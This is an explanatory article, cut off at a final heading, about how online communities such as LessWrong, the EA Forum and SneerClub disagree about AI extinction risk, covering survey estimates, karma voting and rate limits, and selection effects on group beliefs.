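# Social dynamics of disagreement about AI extinction risk in online communities

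## The forums, the range of views and the terms of the dispute

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. People have argued about it on internet forums since the 2000s without reaching agreement, and their estimates of the chance range from below one in a million to near certainty. Participants also vote on one another's posts, hire one another, defer to one another and make fun of one another. Each camp therefore has a ready explanation of why the other believes what it does, and much of the online argument is about those explanations rather than AI.

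In September 2026 the dispute reached the general press. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

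### Where people argue

Much of the early writing on AI extinction risk appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started it in 2009. The people around it are known as the rationalist community. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how many others see them. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, runs on the same software but carries only technical work on alignment. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong.

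The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good. Much of the movement now works on AI risk, but the forum also has posts on malaria and the welfare of farmed chickens. People who worry about extinction therefore regularly meet colleagues there who think the topic gets too much of the movement's funding.

X has no common membership or agreed subject. Employees of AI companies, academics, journalists, investors and campaigners argue there in front of a public that hasn't read the background. Reddit divides the same crowd among separate boards. r/ControlProblem attracts people who fear losing control of AI, while r/singularity attracts mostly people who look forward to advanced AI. r/slatestarcodex, which grew up around the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has a mixture of both. r/SneerClub exists to mock the rationalists.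 Its regulars treat talk of extinction as science fiction or something close to a religion, and its rules discourage debate. Many of them moved to their own site, awful.systems, in 2023, during a protest by Reddit's volunteer moderators against new charges for access to Reddit's data.

### Some terms

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Someone who thinks rain is more likely than not has a credence in rain above 50%. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a specified level of capability, and short timelines predict that this will happen soon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a LessWrong post from August, reported that its forecasters' timelines had become slightly shorter, meaning that they expected milestones such as the automation of coding a little earlier than before.

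Existential risk, or x-risk, covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A future in which people survive under machines they can never overrule would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Estimates of existential risk and extinction risk can differ widely. For example, a person who sees a 35% chance of AI seizing control, and a 25% chance of extinction if it does, would put the chance of extinction by that route at about 9%.

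p(doom) is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, as in "my p(doom) is 20%". Speakers differ on which catastrophe they mean and by when, and some use the number as a badge of membership. Even a figure with a date can lose it in the retelling. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade"; Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated this a week later as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. Her own complaint is that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support.

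An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others believe. If someone reads the arguments and estimates the risk at 5%, then moves to 15% after learning that several people she respects say 30%, her independent impression is still 5%.

### How far apart the estimates are

The estimates that made news in the autumn of 2026 came mostly from inside the AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called his own number absurdly high, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva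 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, agreed on the BBC that an estimate of 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also reports him saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

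Others give higher estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, has given figures above 99%. Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares decline to give a percentage, but their book on superintelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Low estimates of AI extinction risk get fewer headlines. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast various threats to humanity up to 2100. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts, mostly on particular risks. Seven participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and 5% of the others put it at about one in a million or less. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten,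 reports that the organisers hoped prizes and discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but that in most risk categories this did not happen.

Surveys can show whether such people are typical, as long as one keeps track of who answered and what they were asked. For people who work on AI safety, the newest figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Attendees answered in February 2026, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. The question asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and did not mention AI. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment was more likely. The large surveys of the wider effective altruism membership mostly ask which causes deserve resources. In 2022, the most engaged members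 favoured work on AI risk more strongly than less engaged members did, but these answers rank causes and can't be converted into probabilities.

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The extinction question, as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, according to SMARTmania, and the mean answer was 18%, well above the median. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a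 quarter said 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to rely on.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported an objection to an earlier round of the survey, that a question framed in these terms promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers this. The group randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings, one of which set a limit of a hundred years, and all three produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This shows that small changes in wording matter little, but because all three versions name extinction, it cannot show what researchers would have said unprompted.

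The Forecasting Research Institute also keeps a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the round of May and June 2026, when the institute asked panelists about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one answer for a world in which AI stays a capable assistant up to 2030 and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. For an older and much smaller study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed.

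| Who asked | Who answered | Event in the question | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 leaders in AI safety and x-risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| AI Impacts, as reported by SMARTmania | 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 10% |
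| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts on its panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, as told by Astral Codex Ten | Tournament participants, 2022 | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 3% for domain experts, 0.4% for superforecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 participants in a joint study | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 20% for the concerned group, 0.12% for the skeptical group |

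The two 10% figures in the table measure different things. The panel's 2% and 10% are upper limits on its experts' estimates of extinction in each world, because nearly any extinction would also kill a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI Impacts figure includes futures in which everyone survives but humanity is disempowered. Estimates are higher still when less harm counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A headline about "catastrophe" may refer to any of these outcomes. For instance, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts in its survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe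 at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported that survey.

The gap between insiders and outsiders is easier to see on timelines. Half of the summit's respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033, which the organisers defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports how the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a similar question that April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the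 panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. For superforecasters the year was 2047. The panel's definition is stricter because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but looser because it leaves out manual work. It is hard to explain a seventeen-year gap by that difference alone, so the two groups seem to expect different things.

### What the two sides disagree about

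In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the sources of disagreement about AI in transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break what each guest said about AI into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and its supporting premises. Each premise is a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. On existential risk, they compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. They then searched the contradictory pairs for root divergences, which are disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

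Facts supply 19% of the roots of disagreement, but would supply nearly 39% if people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it. Values are also below their expected share, at 11%. Claims about cause and effect make up 40%, against an expected 29%, and forecasts make up 26%, against an expected 11%.

The disagreement between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a well-known skeptic, and Yampolskiy is typical. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace as they have for earlier technologies and friendly AI systems containing hostile ones. Yampolskiy answers that permanent control would require something like the most complex software ever written running for a century without bugs, and that there would be no second attempt after an existential failure. Across the corpus, the pessimists'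 most common argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often reply that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon. Some add that AI would lack the drives that make a creature dangerous, because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution.

Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests rather than forum users, and they say that the reasons people state may differ from the ones that moved them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, which is better evidence that the arguments were extracted accurately than that the disagreements were later sorted accurately. Still, the result fits the forums, where people disagree about how a technology that does not yet exist would behave. Present facts settle little of that, which leaves more room for other influences on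 belief.

### What a social explanation can show

Suppose a programmer came to believe in a high risk of extinction because all her friends did, and would lose those friends if she changed her mind. An outsider can learn nothing from this about whether AI will kill anyone. Philosophers call inferring that a belief is false from how someone acquired it the genetic fallacy. It is the same fallacy to conclude that someone is wrong to think the risk is negligible because he owns shares in a chip company.

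Her history does affect how much her agreement should count with other people. By Bayes' theorem, an outsider who learns that a group believes a claim should multiply the odds that he gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

P(the group believes it, if it is true) ÷ P(the group believes it, if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true before considering that a group believes it. If the group would have an 80% chance of believing the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, the ratio of those probabilities is 4, and he should raise his estimate to about 31%. If loyalty or hiring would give an equally large and sincere group a 76% chance of believing the claim even if it were false, the ratio falls to about 1.05, and his estimate should stay between 10% and 11%.

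*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 language models by 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But developers train these models on largely overlapping text, which probably includes news reports of surveys with medians of 5% and 10%. The models could well have given the same answers whatever the true risk, so all 241 answers together provide hardly more evidence than one.

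The discount applies only to the number of people who agree, not to their arguments. It can reduce the weight of a group's agreement to zero, but the agreement counts against the belief only if the group would have been less likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Someone who raised her credence because so many people agreed should reverse that increase, but she still has to decide whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right about second chances.

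One objection is that anybody can invent such an explanation for any side. A critic can say that people fear AI because fear brings them status, salaries and the thrill of living at the end of history, or that people dismiss it because they own stock, dislike looking foolish or cannot bear the thought. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly, which he called "Bulverism". People on both sides can also interpret the same data in their favor. Severin Field's survey of AI experts found that the least worried tended to know least about the safety literature, which could mean that skeptics have not done the reading or that only the worried bother to read it.

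The objection is right when a critic could have produced an equally plausible explanation whichever view the group held. Such an explanation is no reason to discount the group's agreement. An explanation deserves some weight when it leads to a prediction that could fail. If the AI Impacts median is high because worried researchers are more likely to respond, a survey that gets replies from most of the people it contacts, rather than one in ten, should find a lower median. Explanations of the skeptics' agreement can be tested the same way. Superforecasters share a method, which starts from how often comparable things have happened before, so low figures from eighty of them are not eighty separate confirmations. If the method explains their agreement, estimates from good forecasters who use other methods should vary more.

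## How voting and moderation treat dissenting posts

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers' votes determine most of what other readers see. Long-standing members' votes count for more than newcomers', and critics say that this hides dissent. Moderators answer that it mostly hides bad writing, and that well-argued attacks on the majority view tend to score highly.

### Votes and the front page

LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. The weight of a user's votes depends on their total karma from posts and comments. A single click casts a normal vote, worth 1 point, or 2 points once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote. jimrandomh and other LessWrong users, and EA Forum's *Vote strength*, list the weights of strong votes as follows.

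| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

In the EA Forum discussion *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user who had just learned of this scale complained that insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The gap on the forum was smaller in practice, since the highest-ranked member listed in the discussion had 16,729 karma, which gives a strong vote of 9 points.

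Comments, but not posts, also have a separate agreement vote, which LessWrong introduced in 2022 and the EA Forum soon copied. It doesn't count toward karma or change the order of comments, so a reader can reward a good argument while rejecting its conclusion. The separation is imperfect, though. LessWrong user bhauth complained that little-known factual claims attract disagreement votes, which then prompt other readers to take away karma.

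LessWrong's list of recent posts uses the ranking formula of Hacker News, a news site for programmers, which balances a post's karma, or vote score, against its age. All posts sink over time, but those with more karma sink later, so more people see them and can give them more karma. The site's developers have also worked on a recommendation algorithm that uses clicks and whether people read as far as the comments. They report in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* that votes did little to filter out clickbait.

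LessWrong moderators also sort new posts into Frontpage posts and Personal blogposts, and the default list leaves out Personal blogposts. A Frontpage post has to be relevant to the site's main interests, unlikely to become dated, and written to explain rather than persuade. Moderators generally keep divisive topics and discussions of the community off the front page. A technical objection to an argument for extinction can therefore appear there, while a post accusing the rationalists of groupthink about extinction probably won't. The EA Forum has similarly given posts about its own community less weight in the ranking. On LessWrong, moderators also choose about three Frontpage posts a week to curate, and these are emailed to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

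### Rate limits

In 2023 LessWrong began to restrict automatically how often users with low scores can write. Raemon (2023), in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, sets out the rules, which he designed as a member of the site's team. The EA Forum later adopted the same system. "Recent karma" means the karma from a user's last 20 posts and comments, not counting the user's own votes. These were the main limits in January 2025, with some intermediate steps left out:

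| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 post a week; also 1 comment every three days if total karma is 500 or less |
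| Karma of −30 or lower on the past month's writing, at least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma −60 or lower, at least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 post every four weeks |

Suppose a newcomer has written three comments, each with one ordinary upvote, for a total of 3 karma. A user with 10,000 karma then strongly downvotes one of them. That comment falls from 1 point to −8, which moves it down the thread and may hide it until readers click to expand it. The newcomer's total falls to −6. Cancelling the strong vote would take nine ordinary upvotes from people with under 1,000 karma, or five from people with more. Until the newcomer gains at least six points, they can write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks. If the same user strongly downvoted a post with ten ordinary upvotes, it would rank like a post of the same age with one upvote.

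Raemon told a user who complained about this that a single downvote cannot trigger a limit. That fits the limits that require several downvoters, but the rule for negative total karma, as he published it, does not require them. He acknowledged that this rule would sometimes be unfair to new users who post in good faith, and compared it to a spam filter that lets people try again the next day.

Established users have complained as well. After hitting a limit, bhauth sarcastically advised users never to reply to a foolish comment but just to strongly downvote it, and, if they get limited, to post comments that nobody will vote on until the bad ones drop out of their last 20. Raemon conceded that requiring a minimum number of downvoters worked poorly, because anyone who comments a lot picks up a few downvoters, and one more strong vote can then be enough to trigger a limit. He also thought the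 system probably shouldn't have been limiting bhauth. Another user reported a seven-day wait to reply after an argument over a comment written with the help of AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad".

Habryka had earlier written that very few people were affected. In a copy of the thread, that comment has −12 points and the criticism it answered has 28. LessWrong voters don't automatically side with the people in charge, at least on moderation.

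The moderators argue that the limits are needed to keep the site readable. They review about 20 posts and comments from newer users every day, and Raemon writes that the low-scoring ones are usually badly argued, hard to read, rude, or repetitions of old debates. Because AI brings so many newcomers, the team holds new users who write about it to an especially high standard. In *LW team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator suggested referring people who make a familiar argument to the earlier discussion and asking them to return once they have something that the last dozen new users didn't. The team also considers a rate limit milder than a ban. As a moderator explained in *What's with all the bans recently?*, a rate-limited user can still object to the decision and take part in discussions of their own posts.

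None of these rules mentions a position on AI, and a newcomer who predicts imminent human extinction faces the same limits as one who calls the whole subject science fiction. But strict limits on newcomers have more effect on whichever side has more of them, which is probably the skeptics on a site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

Vote weighting raises a similar problem. In April 2025 the EA Forum thread *Poll* asked members to vote on the statement *Vote power should scale with karma*. NickLaing, one of the forum's high-karma users, agreed but thought the existing gap in vote power was too wide, because a couple of heavy downvotes could bury a reasonable comment. A defender of the system replied that weighted votes keep moderation manageable, that people with high karma tend to have good taste in posts, and that strong downvotes mostly don't go to good writing. A third participant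 was more concerned that people choose how often to vote strongly, so a small group can outvote a larger one that uses ordinary votes. This participant proposed counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. Downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points would then count as 9, 2 and 2, subtracting 13 points instead of 24.

*Revisiting the karma system* raises the objection that matters most for arguments about extinction, that the most active members are likely to be the most committed and to hold the group's usual beliefs. They would cast more of the votes even if every vote counted equally, and weighting votes by karma multiplies their influence. This harms dissenters if people earn karma by writing what the regulars already think, because the weighting then entrenches the majority view. If people earn it by judging arguments well, the weighting helps good posts of every kind.

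### How skeptical posts have scored

Both forums keep a page that collects posts on skepticism about AI risk. The scores below come from a 13 September 2026 copy of EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* and a 2 February 2026 copy of LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism*. A dash means the page doesn't list the post.

| Post | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuño Sempere's "skepticism braindump" on existential risk from AI (2023) | 442 | – |
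| Lukas Trötzmüller, "Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety" (2022) | 293 | – |
| Katja Grace, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022) | 287 | 375 |
| Quintin Pope's objections to a Yudkowsky interview (2023) | 166 | 363 |
| titotal, "The bullseye framework: My case against AI doom" (2023) | 76 | 90 |
| Yarrow Bouchard, "On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI" (2025) | 46 | – |
| titotal, "Why AGI systems will not be fanatical maximisers" (2023) | 43 | 5 |
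| Zed Tarar, "Red-teaming existential risk from AI" (2023) | 30 | – |
| Toni Muendel, "AGI Isn't Close" (2022) | −8 | – |

Dissenting posts sometimes do well on these forums, so it is wrong to say that they vote down everyone who doubts the danger. Raemon points to two older examples on LessWrong. A critique of Yudkowsky's institute by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was the site's most upvoted post for a long time, and readers also warmly received the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. A post with a modest score can still draw discussion. Bouchard's drew 54 comments, more than twice as many as Grace's did on the EA Forum, and much of the discussion was a detailed argument about benchmarks.

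It is harder to dismiss the narrower accusation that a skeptical post has to be better than a worried one to get the same score. Raemon partly concedes this. In his experience, poor posts that agree with the LessWrong consensus usually get a few upvotes, while poor posts that disagree with it usually get a few downvotes. He thinks good dissenting posts usually do very well. If he is right, the bias hurts only weak dissent. But this is his impression from watching votes, and he belongs to the same community as the voters. A reader who finds the standard arguments convincing will tend to see an attack on them as poorly argued.

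The list of scores can't settle this, because it doesn't include equally good posts that express worry about AI risk for comparison. Scores also depend on how many people were reading the forum that year and how well they knew the author. Several of the most successful skeptics were insiders. Grace, for instance, leads AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers. Her standing may have won her votes, or she may have known which rebuttals to answer.

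titotal, who writes under a pseudonym, posted the piece on fanatical maximisers to both forums at the same minute, and it got 43 points on one and 5 on the other. The quality of the text can't explain that difference. Hostility to skeptics on LessWrong doesn't explain it well either, since titotal's next post on the list, thirteen days later, did better there than on the EA Forum, and Pope's got more than twice as many points there. Five strong votes of 8 points would be enough to produce the whole gap, so it may owe a good deal to chance.

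Nobody seems to have published a systematic analysis of how people vote on skeptical posts. *Improving Karma* comes closest. It proposes comparing EA Forum karma with the results of the Decade Review, in which users picked the forum's best posts. That would show whether karma matches the community's considered judgement, but it would miss any bias that the voters and reviewers share. A better test would be to remove the names and scores from skeptical and worried posts, have outsiders rate the arguments, and check whether posts with equal ratings had earned equal karma.

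### Two threads

A post's score is a poor guide to how people talk to a dissenter. In November 2023 Zed Tarar posted *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* on the EA Forum. He was an outsider who had worked on a US government programme to buy up loose anti-aircraft missiles in Libya. He argued that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy, that estimates of extinction risk should start from a historical rate of zero, and that motivated reasoning could explain why so many experts are afraid. He wanted regulation to deal with harms people can already observe.

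Several regulars welcomed Tarar, and two hoped he would stay. titotal mostly agreed with him and blamed the forum's high estimates partly on "subtle groupthink". Others replied point by point. One noted that a species can only observe a history in which it has survived, so a record of zero extinctions is weaker evidence than it seems. Another said that optimists are as likely to be biased as pessimists, and that Tarar had mistaken Yudkowsky's near-certainty for the view of effective altruists in general. Tarar accepted that "armchair psychoanalysis" wasn't useful. When the same commenter then suggested that he retract or reword some of his claims about the movement, Tarar compared the request to the way political parties blame their embarrassments on a vocal minority.

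This is good evidence that an outsider can get a serious hearing. It is weaker evidence about how worried members treat outsiders, because the two people who urged him to stay were titotal and a commenter who also counted as a skeptic by the forum's standards. The post's 30 points fit either explanation of low scores, because regulars had met most of his arguments before and he was a newcomer telling them they were fooling themselves.

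SneerClub had the opposite kind of dissenter in 2023. In *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?* a member who enjoyed the mockery admitted to taking AI risk very seriously, and linked to a public statement about the danger signed by many AI researchers. Some regulars replied with substantive arguments, saying that surveillance, automated weapons and unsafe factory software were real dangers but a superintelligence that kills everyone with a virus was not. Others said the signatories wanted money or publicity, though a few regulars thought the LessWrong crowd was sincere but wrong. One participant objected that some signatories were respected researchers with no stake in AI safety, and was told that a physics professor talking about a perpetual motion machine doesn't make it more plausible. The same participant said contempt for the idea had become as fixed on SneerClub as Yudkowsky's ideas were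 on LessWrong.

A moderator then locked the thread, calling it a demonstration of "why sneerclub is not debate club". One commenter, who had been defending LessWrong's arguments, claimed in an added note to have been banned for disagreeing. The moderator did not mention a ban in the locking message, so the only evidence for it is the commenter's claim. The lock was consistent with the board's rules on debate. But the board's apparent agreement is poor evidence about AI, because the lock prevented members who might have argued the other way from continuing.

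## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

A group's average estimate of AI extinction risk can rise substantially without any member changing their mind, if people who think the risk is high are more likely to join or less likely to leave. Statisticians call this a selection effect. It can happen without anyone silencing dissenters, though downvotes that discourage skeptical newcomers would add to it.

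### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people hear the arguments for AI extinction risk. Afterwards, 100 put the risk at 50%, 300 at 10% and 600 at 1%. More worried people are keener to join a community that discusses the problem, so half of those at 50% join, a tenth of those at 10% and a hundredth of those at 1%. Later, the members at 1% get tired of being outnumbered and all leave, along with half of those at 10%.

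| Stage | At 50% | At 10% | At 1% | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the arguments | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| Joined | 50 | 30 | 6 | 86 | about 33% |
| Remained | 50 | 15 | 0 | 65 | about 41% |

The average estimate of extinction risk is 24 points higher among people who joined than among everyone who heard the arguments, and it rises another 8 points as some members leave. Most of the increase therefore happens before anyone posts. The median rises more, from 1% among people who heard the arguments to 50% among those who joined.

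The rise at the joining stage follows a general formula:

average of joiners = average of hearers + Cov(credence, chance of joining) ÷ average chance of joining

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is about 0.0207, and dividing it by the average chance of joining, 0.086, gives the 24 points. It would be zero if worried and unworried people were equally likely to join, or if everyone had the same estimate after hearing the arguments. Selection can therefore have the largest effect where people's initial estimates are far apart, as they are on AI extinction.

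An outsider who knew the joining rates could correct for them by counting each member at 50% twice, each member at 10% ten times and each member at 1% a hundred times, which brings the average back to 8.6%. This method fails after the departures because nobody at 1% is left to count, so even the right corrections for everyone else would give an average of 20%.

Communities that mock the fear of AI extinction also disproportionately attract people who think the risk is low. If a fifth of the people who put the risk at 1% and a fiftieth of those who put it at 10% joined such a forum, it would have 126 members and an average estimate of 1.4%. Someone who visited both forums would find a confident majority in each, even though their members came from the same population.

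Real surveys show gaps like those selection produces. The AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit, for instance, gave a much higher median estimate than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, although the two questions differed. But the gap would look the same if the leaders understood the problem better. The arithmetic shows that selection could explain the gap, but confirming that it does would require measuring who joins and who leaves.

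Members can also change their minds after they join. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses group polarization, in which people who discuss a question together often end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Surveying the same people before they joined and again a few years later could distinguish this effect from selection. If only selection were at work, the group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise while each person's estimate stayed the same.

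### Evaporative cooling

Writers on LessWrong have long used the term "evaporative cooling" for what happens to a group's beliefs when members leave. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, borrowed it from a method physicists use to chill a gas. They hold the atoms in a trap that only unusually fast ones can escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. In the analogy, the fast atoms are a group's doubters, and cold stands for fanaticism. When something embarrasses the group, the doubters get fed up and leave first. Discussion then runs between the extreme members and the slightly less extreme ones, which shifts what counts as the middle position.

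Yudkowsky suspected that after the doubters leave, the people who remain encourage one another and individually become more fanatical. This polarization does not necessarily follow from the doubters' departure.

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes how many followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, after learning of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, went with him to a looser version of her philosophy. The Ayn Rand Institute is reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. The example closest to an AI forum is a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed human limits. A small group of social democrats there insulted every libertarian, most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. This account is Yudkowsky's recollection as a member of the list, and he gives no counts.

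He advised groups to tolerate dissenters until well after expelling them seems justified, because once a group expels its oddest member, the next oddest takes that place. He thought even an articulate crank who disagrees with everything could be useful, since people with milder objections would no longer stand alone. But he also thought that a technical list has to exclude uninformed people to get any work done, which is roughly how LessWrong's moderators defend their rate limits. One commenter replied that excluding dissenters makes a group move faster whether or not it is heading in the right direction. Members who are sure of their conclusions will usually assume that it is.

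### The prophecy that failed

Yudkowsky's argument started from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. According to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. In his view, people who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy couldn't bear to admit it was wrong. Yudkowsky offered a different explanation. One member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to appear, and losing the most skeptical people might make a group more fervent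 on average without making any one person more fervent.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes the assumption in both explanations that the group became more fervent. He worked partly from Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. They wrote to editors, planned a book and lectured visiting teenagers about being among the chosen. The group dissolved after the predicted date passed, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

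Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered far more than they admitted, so some of the fervour the book describes was their own doing. The followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he ridiculed Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. When he came back and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and wrote a message saying that the group's goodness had saved the world. One of the paid observers invented a prophetic dream and faked psychic messages.

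Kelly's account partly fits the evaporative cooling story. Doubters left early, including a new follower who went for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back, but no hardened core remained to carry on. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that shrank after its own failed prediction, consistent with the theory, but also lost conviction and enthusiasm. He also argues that surviving cults are easier to find and study, and that this selection effect led scholars to think cults survive failed prophecies. Of the five groups that one influential review counted as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members and one could not be traced.

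In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly focuses on recruitment and pays too little attention to how Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also doubts that a flawed study weakens the idea of cognitive dissonance much. Kelly replies in effect that the book made a claim about one prophecy, and that Martin doesn't defend that prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. However, he found no record of the Laugheads formally recanting, and the group did act as if it still believed for a few days after the prophecy failed.

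The dispute weakens the expectation that the remaining members will hold their beliefs more firmly after a shock, since the best-known example of that probably didn't happen. A forum's average estimate of extinction risk will still rise if the people who leave have lower estimates than the people who stay.

### Leaving effective altruism

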